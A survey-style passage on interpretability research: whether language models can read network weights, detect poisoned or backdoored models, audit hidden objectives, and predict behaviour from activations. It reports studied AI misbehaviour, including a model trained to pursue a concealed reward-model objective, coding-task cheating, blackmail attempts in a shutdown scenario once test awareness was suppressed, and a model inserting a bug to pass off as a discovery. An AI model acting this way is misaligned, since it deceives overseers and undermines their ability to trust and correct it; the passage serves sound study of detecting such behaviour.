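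Much of this information is easy to see, however. The networks receive the game as a ten-by-ten grid, with separate inputs for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. The prompt labels these inputs, so each weight in the first layer belongs to a known square and a known kind of object. Weights from an input that is never active during training stay close to their small starting values. A simple plot of the weights' sizes therefore shows where each kind of object appeared during training, and a person can easily spot the corridors of Pac-Man in it.

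To find out whether Astra could read more than this layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games outside the original experiment. Astra described where things were much better than what they did. In Whac-A-Mole, moles pop up from nine holes, and the player hits a mole by going to it and then choosing "do nothing". Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts. An earlier network with less training used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But Astra described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another game, a falling asteroid has to dodge bullets from a spaceship. Astra correctly described the moving hazards but never identified the ship as their source.

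Kundu's replication, which used Claude Opus 5.5, removed the spatial layout by using networks that play Atari games from the console's 128 bytes of memory. He wrote the grading rules for each experiment before making any request. Claude named three of the four games, getting 14 of 20 attempts right, though public lists of what each byte stands for may have helped. Claude also recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained, so it was not just finding a game in any set of numbers.

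Other answers in Kundu's tests seem to have been guesses. Claude examined the middle layers of three small language models, one trained on English, one on Python code and one on Japanese in Latin letters. It named English as the training text in all 15 attempts. Yet in the same attempts it correctly identified the attention head that copies earlier text, which one can find by multiplying tables of weights.

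A control in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) separates the two abilities more clearly. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 a network of about 127,000 weights that sorts pictures into ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. The pictures come from CIFAR-10, a collection so widely used that many documents list its classes in the usual order. Claude recognised the collection and, in a later test, named all ten classes correctly. Ahmed then changed the order, moving the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7.

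The network worked as well as before, and Claude still correctly grouped outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 from the weights. But it named them according to the usual order of the classes, so it labelled the outputs for cars and trucks as deer and horses. All nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. A reader who had followed the weights from the picture to the output would not have needed the order. In another network, trained on satellite images, Claude labelled the output for trees "frog", apparently because that output responded to green.

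Ahmed ran the relabelled test only once, and he did not test Astra. The result shows that a correct name is weak evidence of reading if the name is famous. It doesn't show that a language model with a calculator would fail, because nobody could easily trace 127,000 weights by hand in one reply. The network's size matters too. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) summarises results from Liu and Yang, who found that Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457.

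Repairing a model's behaviour is also weak evidence of understanding it. Takehi and colleagues reported that Astra raised a small language model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. Astra traced this tendency to one direction in the activations of two layers and removed that direction. In Kundu's replication, Claude raised the same model's score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1% with changes only at the output, which made word choice more random and altered how readily the model wrote "Wait" or ended its reasoning. The added randomness alone raised the score to about 21%.

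Two different edits thus fixed much the same fault. Each shows that the edited weights can control the looping but, as with ROME's edits to facts, neither shows where the fault came from. The looping may not even have a single source, since interrupting any step that helps sustain a loop can presumably stop it.

### Why written networks can be read back

The clearest case of reading behaviour from weights involves a network that nobody trained. In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against bricks. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write all 20,486 weights of a Breakout network without running any code, and its three networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Takehi and colleagues had reported 517. Astra also wrote networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of the game, which scored about 515 on average. A network it wrote for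 the normal game scored almost nothing on either version, so Astra cannot simply have remembered a finished network.

The researchers then gave the weights of one such network to two language models and asked each to turn it into an ordinary computer program. They let the models analyse the weights with code but told them not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The programs also showed that the network ignores the bricks and only keeps the ball in play.

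The models did equally well with written networks that played Breakout terribly, including one that scored 1, and their programs reproduced the mistakes. This is strong evidence that the models had read the weights, since they might have written a sensible Breakout program without paying much attention to them.

These networks are readable because Astra designed them as programs, first deciding on a strategy and then choosing weights to carry it out. Only 815 weights in its Breakout network are nonzero, and only six of the 32 first-layer units do anything. Two track the ball's direction, and four predict the column where it will land. Weights with values in the hundreds then make the second-layer units act as switches.

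To see why large weights help, suppose a unit has to detect whether the ball will land to the right of the paddle. It multiplies the distance in columns by 200, subtracts 100 and passes the result through a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the ball will land one column to the right, the result is 100, which becomes practically 1. If it will land at the paddle or to the left, the result is −100 or less, which becomes practically 0. Distances are whole numbers of columns, so the unit is always practically on or off, and one can replace it with the line "if the ball will land to the right". If the unit instead multiplied by 0.08 and subtracted 0.04, it would give 0.51 for one column to the right and 0.49 for a ball at the paddle. Its effect would then depend on what many other units were doing, and no single line of code could replace it.

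Ordinary training produces weights of the second kind. A comparable network that learned Breakout by trial and error used nearly all of its weights, and their typical size was 0.08. Training changes any weight if doing so reduces the error, whether or not the change gives a unit a function that someone could name. As a result, language models store even simple concepts in a distributed way, according to t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box*. OpenAI has tried to prevent this by training a transformer in which most connections are missing. One of its researchers estimated that this model was at most as capable as GPT-1, which dates from 2018.

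Researchers can sometimes find the rule a trained network follows in its weights, as they did with the addition network. That network also spreads its method over many weights, but its task has one compact solution, which becomes clear when the method is described in terms of waves. Most of what networks learn may have no short description.

Handwritten digits are a good test because people recognise a 9 without being able to say exactly what makes it one. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises digits, without showing it any images.

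| How the digit classifier was made | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Astra wrote the weights (average of three attempts) | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Ordinary training on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Astra's networks recognised most of the 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s. They did much better than the 10% expected from guessing, so Astra can turn a rough idea of how digits look into weights. But the trained network has learned a good deal that Astra did not put into words or numbers. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It compares writing weights from a specification to compiling a program into machine code, whereas learning from examples has to proceed without the specification.

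The form in which a network stores knowledge matters a great deal. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) let three language models, including Claude, design any kind of network to answer school science questions and write its weights. All three chose a table with one fact per row. For example, when the question is which adaptation helps a bird fly, Claude's table gives "hollow bones" a support of 70 because one row contains the fact that hollow bones make birds light. No row gives a wrong option more than 22.

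Claude's first table had 4,288 such rows and answered 50.8% of the four-option questions correctly. When it used only the best row for each option, it answered 49.1% correctly. Deleting a row at random changed about one answer in 3,530. When Claude wrote the same facts into a transformer, they interfered with one another, and the network did worse than a plain keyword search of the sentences. A trained language model with 752 million weights answered 82.1% correctly. The table is easy to read for the same reason Evans's list speaker is easy to describe, and it has the same weakness, since it can do little with a question that none of its rows covers.

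### Looking for a hidden trigger

One practical reason to read weights is to find a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Testers may never see the behaviour by running the network, because they would have to find the trigger by chance, but the weights must contain the backdoor in some form.

Goworek and colleagues trained two language models with 190 million weights each and poisoned one so that it produced gibberish whenever a particular keyword appeared in its input. They gave Astra both model files as text, told it that one was poisoned, and did not let it run any code. Astra picked out the poisoned model in all ten runs, which would happen by guessing about once in a thousand times. When the researchers instead poisoned a finished model with a little extra training, Astra was right in seven runs out of ten. Guessing would do at least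 that well about 17% of the time.

Astra did not find the trigger or describe what it did in any of these runs. In all ten successful runs, its evidence was that the embeddings of a few special tokens, which hardly occur in normal text, looked trained in the poisoned model but untrained in the clean one. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. A backdoor that produced ordinary sentences might have left no such trace. All ten runs used the same two models, so they show that Astra notices this sign reliably, but they are little evidence of how often it would succeed with other models.

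A harder test used adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. Astra could tell an adapter for lying or fraud from a harmless one in 23 of 32 cases, but could not identify what the bad one did. When the harmful behaviour depended on a trigger, Astra did no better than chance.

Another approach is to train a model to read weights. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to take the weights of tiny transformers as input. They first trained it to predict a tiny transformer's output in a single step, but its accuracy stalled at 45%. They calculated that a model could reach 45.1% while ignoring the weights of the MLP layer, and theirs had learned this shortcut. When the model did one multiplication at a time and ordinary code handled the remaining steps, it reached 99% accuracy on networks that were not in its training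 data. It could therefore extract the numbers it needed, but it could not carry out the whole chain of steps by itself.

To find backdoors, Kabra and colleagues trained their reader on questions about harmless oddities, such as units that never become active. Its training included no backdoors. They then had it score 100 networks, half of them with backdoors, for how suspicious they looked. A network with the simplest kind of backdoor scored higher than a clean one 93% of the time. Across four kinds, some designed to escape detection, the figure was 81%. Simple statistical tests of the weights did well on some kinds and no better than guessing on others, so the trained reader is probably the better choice when the kind of backdoor is unknown.

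Its error rate would still be a serious problem in practice. At a setting that catches 94% of the simplest backdoors, it also flags 20% of clean networks. If 10 networks in 1,000 had one of these backdoors, it would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag 198 clean ones. Kabra and colleagues add that it detects statistical side effects of a backdoor rather than the mechanism itself, much as Astra had noticed the odd tokens.

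*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) compared several language models on 42 tasks of reading, repairing and writing weights. The best models could read small networks and write working controllers, but they could not tell impossible edits from difficult ones. A reader used to declare a network safe must be able to recognise when the weights do not support an answer. Size is also an obstacle. Kabra and colleagues' reader examined transformers with about 2,000 weights. Feeding in every weight becomes impractical beyond a few million, and even a small language model such as Qwen3.5-0.8B has about 800 million.

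## Predicting what language models will do from their internals

Even if researchers cannot interpret all of a large model's weights, they can record its activations while it runs. These recordings help predict what the model will do if they reveal something its answers do not, such as whether it behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the steps behind individual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024. Single units in such a model typically respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for its MLP layers that approximates their output using 30 million *features*. A feature is a pattern of activity that occurs only occasionally and often matches something a person can name, such as Texas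 or a number ending in 6.

For a given prompt, an *attribution graph* shows which features were active and how much each contributed to other features and to the answer. The program adds correction terms wherever the replacement model differs from the original, and it copies the original's attention patterns, so the graph doesn't show how those patterns were computed. The program then removes weak contributions, and the researchers group features with similar meanings by hand.

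The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One estimates the sum: features for "near 36" and "near 60" lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the exact last digit: a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two paths together give the right answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues compare this mismatch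 with choice blindness experiments, in which people shown a photograph they had rejected often explained why they had chosen it.

Knowing which method a model actually uses to add helps predict its mistakes. Someone who adds 36 and 59 but forgets to carry the 1 gets 85 instead of 95. A fault in a model's pathway for approximating the sum could also produce 85, but it could cause the same kind of error in sums that need no carrying.

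The researchers tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model completed a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, a task that few people watching would have guessed involved addition. To predict the year, the model apparently added 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

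Lindsey and colleagues chose their published examples from the prompts where their graphs gave them satisfying insight, which they estimate were about a quarter of those they tried. Even these examples cover only a small fraction of what the model does. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to explain the attention patterns.

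A graph also describes only one prompt. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* sorts explanations partly by how far they generalise, and by that measure a single graph is very narrow. Comparing graphs can suggest a more general explanation. When researchers asked Claude which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, it replied that it could find no such person. Features for "can't answer" seem to be active by default, and features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. Activating the "known answer" features made the model name a sport for Batkin.

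This suggests that a model is most likely to invent facts about people whose names it recognises but about whom it has stored little information. But the researchers had to change the features far more than the model does on its own, and activating "unknown name" features did not make it refuse to answer questions about Jordan. The graphs probably captured only part of the mechanism.

### A blind search for a hidden objective

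In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a model's hidden aim. During training, a program called a reward model often scores a language model's answers. The researchers taught a language model that reward models have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and trained it to satisfy these biases without admitting it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it was trained.

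The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its replies, did not. The successful teams' techniques included searching the training data, getting the model to behave in revealing ways, and using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features. The training data included documents about the biases, so this result does not show how much the teams would have found from the activations alone.

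In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison, because their investigator never saw the training data. They studied 33 finished models that had been trained further, or *fine-tuned*, on one narrow subject. They gave each fine-tuned model and its original the same 10,000 random texts, subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the differences.

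The texts were unrelated to the subject of the fine-tuning, but the differences often revealed it. For example, one model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers translated its difference into words, the top word was "cat". Adding a multiple of the difference to a model's activations also made it write text much like its training data.

They then asked GPT-5 to work out what each model had learned. In every condition, GPT-5 also received the model's answers to 20 standard prompts.

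| What GPT-5 could use | General subject found | Specific details found |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 further prompts | 39% | 1% |
| Activation differences, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and up to 5 further prompts | 91% | 30% |

Here the internals clearly revealed something that conversation did not, but this advantage seems to come from how narrow the training was. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, GPT-5 no longer identified the subject reliably, although most of the models still learned the intended facts fairly well. The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that methods may look better in experiments on narrowly trained models than they would on commercial models.

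### Broad misbehaviour along a few directions

Narrow training can change much more than the behaviour it targets. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then sometimes gave dangerous advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans. They call this *emergent misalignment*. It did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone did not cause it.

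In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared a model's features before and after such training. Among the features that changed, the one most strongly tied to the misbehaviour also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models misbehave less.

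As with edits to facts, showing that a direction can control a behaviour does not prove that it normally does. The evidence is better here because training had already strengthened the feature before anyone intervened. The stronger feature also explains how training on code could affect medical advice, since one change in the model's general character would affect both.

Runjin Chen and colleagues came closer to predicting behavior with *persona vectors* (2025), directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. By measuring how training examples activated these directions, they could flag data that would give a model an unwanted trait before training on it. This method predicts a general tendency but not what the model will do on a particular occasion.

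### Facts a model does not state

A model's activations can also reveal knowledge that is missing from its answers. In *Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues collected right and wrong answers to factual questions. They scored each answer by the probability that the model would produce it, and separately by a probe of the model's activations. With each method, they measured how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one.

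Suppose a question has two acceptable answers and three wrong ones, which makes six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the model gives the right answer a higher probability in three pairs, its external score is 3/6 = 0.5. If the probe scores the right answer higher in all six, the model's internal score is 1. Across three open models, internal scores were on average 40% higher than external ones. In some cases the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

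Probes can find information that a model does not use, and this probe also had an easier task, because it only had to recognise a right answer, whereas the model had to produce one. Nevertheless, the result means that even a thousand failures to produce a fact are weak evidence that a model has not stored it. A different prompt or a little more training might get the model to state the fact, as happened with models that seemed to have unlearned facts.

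### Putting activations into words

A probe predicts only the property it was trained to predict. Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models, which they call *Activation Oracles*, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. A natural-language autoencoder needs no question. One part writes a description of the activations, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone.

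Gurnee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that tools of this kind risk confabulation, which means producing fluent claims with no basis in the activations. One way to check the tools is to test them on models with a known secret. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles recovered information that a model had learned in fine-tuning, even when the input text did not mention it. The omission matters because activations also carry the input text, and a good reader could guess much of what a model is likely to be doing from that text alone.

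The autoencoder has a built-in check because leaving something important out of the description should make the reconstruction worse. But a good reconstruction does not guarantee that everything in the description is true. For example, a description might correctly mention a spider and its legs but also claim that the model is nervous. If the part of the autoencoder that does the reconstruction ignores that claim, the reconstruction will be just as good. To test the claim, researchers would have to change the supposed nervousness and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

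Gurnee and colleagues' own tool, the *Jacobian lens*, produces single words instead of sentences and needs no second language model. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activations would change the model's last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. The average over 1,000 texts is a table of numbers, J. For activations h, the lens then gives every word in the vocabulary a score:

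lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here W is the model's own table for turning its last layer into word scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. J is an average over many texts, so the top words are ones these activations generally make the model more likely to say, even if it is not about to say them.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in the activations, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In a much simplified example, if the activations were (3, 1, 5), where 3 is the strength of "spider", 1 is the strength of "ant" and 5 stands for everything else, the swap would change them to (1, 3, 5). Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping in a random alternative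 produced the answer that matched the alternative 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The words in the lens account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations, and they do not control everything the model does. When the model read a Spanish passage and researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" among these words, it answered that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Someone relying only on the lens would have predicted the answers correctly but expected the continuation to be in French. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the difference between these tasks to that between planning where to go shopping and adjusting one's posture.

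A commentary by Neel Nanda, published alongside one by Dehaene and colleagues, includes an independent replication of some of these findings on an open model. The lens shows only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its readings.

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to Marks and colleagues' model with the hidden objective. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's answers, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model without the objective. This was easier than the blind audit because the researchers already knew which words to look for.

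In a second case, they examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When it began to answer ordinary requests for code, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly". The lens had already shown those words after the model read documents about cheating, but before it practised coding in training. The words could therefore be a sign of deceptive intent or, as Minder and colleagues' results suggest, a trace of the documents' subject.

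### Does the model know it is a test?

A model that recognises tests could behave well during them and badly elsewhere, so its test results would be a poor guide to its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues examined this with a fictional scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email. The model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him.

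The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the scenario. In 180 runs, the model never attempted blackmail. The researchers then removed the directions for these words and others about testing. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. If the removal had made no difference, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the altered runs would have been less than 1 in 8,000.

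This is the best evidence here that a model's internals can reveal something about its behaviour that ordinary testing misses. The model's clean record depended partly on recognising the test. However, its written reasoning already showed that it recognised the test in most runs. The intervention added evidence that this recognition affected its behaviour. Even without this recognition, the model refused in 93% of runs, often on ethical grounds.

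Anthropic now includes such evidence in some of its system cards, the reports that companies publish when they release a model. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test somewhat increased misbehaviour in some evaluations. Gurnee and colleagues describe a case from the Opus 4.5 card in which the model ignored fake search results and reported ones it had made up. The lens showed "injection" and "fraud" as the model read the fake results, which suggests that it took them for an attempt to manipulate it rather than overlooking them.

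During the audit before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software, then inserted one and planned to present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed its plan and "fake" before it had written anything about deception. Anyone who watched the model edit the code could have discovered the fabrication, so the internal evidence mainly helps to show that the model acted deliberately.

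OpenAI's GPT-5 card (2025) relied more on the reasoning the model writes before answering. A monitoring program found signs of deception in 2.1% of GPT-5's responses, compared with 4.8% for an earlier model, o3. Written reasoning is much easier to read than activations, and it can contain whole plans. But a model's account of what it did can differ from what happened inside it, as in the example of adding 36 and 59.

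### From active concepts to beliefs and aims

Before Claude replied in the blackmail scenario, the lens also showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". The unaltered model never attempted blackmail in the 180 runs, so treating these words as a plan would have led to a wrong prediction. A reader cannot tell from the words whether the model intended to threaten someone, was considering it, or had merely noticed that someone could.

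In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that most current methods leave out *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that it is raining or wanting to stay dry. We usually explain people's behavior by these attitudes. A person can have different attitudes to the same content. She may believe that the company will shut down the program, hope that it will, or only imagine it. A list of active features, such as "company", "program" and "shutdown", doesn't distinguish these cases or show who is shutting down what.

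Chalmers's goal is what he calls *thought logging*, a running record of an AI system's relevant attitudes, including what it believes, what it wants and how probable it thinks various things are. Such a record would be much more useful for prediction, because it would support predictions that the word "password" in a lens does not. For example, if a model believes that a file contains a password and wants to get into an account, it will probably open the file, and it will probably look elsewhere if it learns that someone has moved the password.

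No current method produces such a log. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens treats a model's activity as a loose collection of concepts and doesn't capture how those concepts fit together. Activation Oracles and natural-language autoencoders improve on this by producing sentences, but a sentence such as "the model wants to avoid shutdown" is still a guess until someone tests it.

Dispositionalists would add that the belief may not correspond to any single inner state. If so, the log would have to summarise many states and the behaviour they support. It could still predict well, even if it described the system at a higher level than its features, as Dennett's intentional stance does for chess programs.

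### How much depends on the prompt and the tools?

Sceptics object that a model's internals only partly determine its behaviour. The same weights can run in a chat window or in a program that edits files, searches the web and saves notes for later. For example, after safety training, the model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked on code with tools. Its weights were the same in both settings, so predicting what it would do required knowing which setting it was in.

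A model may also do some of its working outside the network, in the text it writes. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest words in the lens, Claude solved far fewer mathematics problems if it had to answer at once, but the drop was much smaller if it could write out its steps. The written steps contained what Claude would otherwise have had to hold in its activations, and anyone could read them without special tools.

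A language model's prompt, notes and tool results affect its choices only by changing its activations. Its weights determine how it responds to each of these inputs, as the structure of a glass determines how it responds to a blow. Predicting a particular choice therefore requires knowing both the weights and the inputs.

Experiments that keep the prompts and task fixed also show that internals affect behavior. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write honest reflections if someone interrupted its work and asked for them, then tested it without asking for any. The test put the model in the position of having invented a software bug and had it report on its progress. A grader scored the reports for dishonesty from 0 to 1, and the average fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after it. Words such as "truth" and "ethical" had also become more prominent in the lens. Removing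 the directions for such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25.

This answers the claim that the setting decides everything, but not the weaker claim that the setting often matters more than anything researchers can now read inside a model. To compare the two, researchers could ask one group to predict a model's behavior in new situations from the prompt, the tools and earlier transcripts, and give a second group the model's activations as well. Both groups would record their predictions before the model ran. Minder and colleagues made nearly this comparison, but they asked GPT-5 to identify a model's past training, which is easier to check than what the model will do next.
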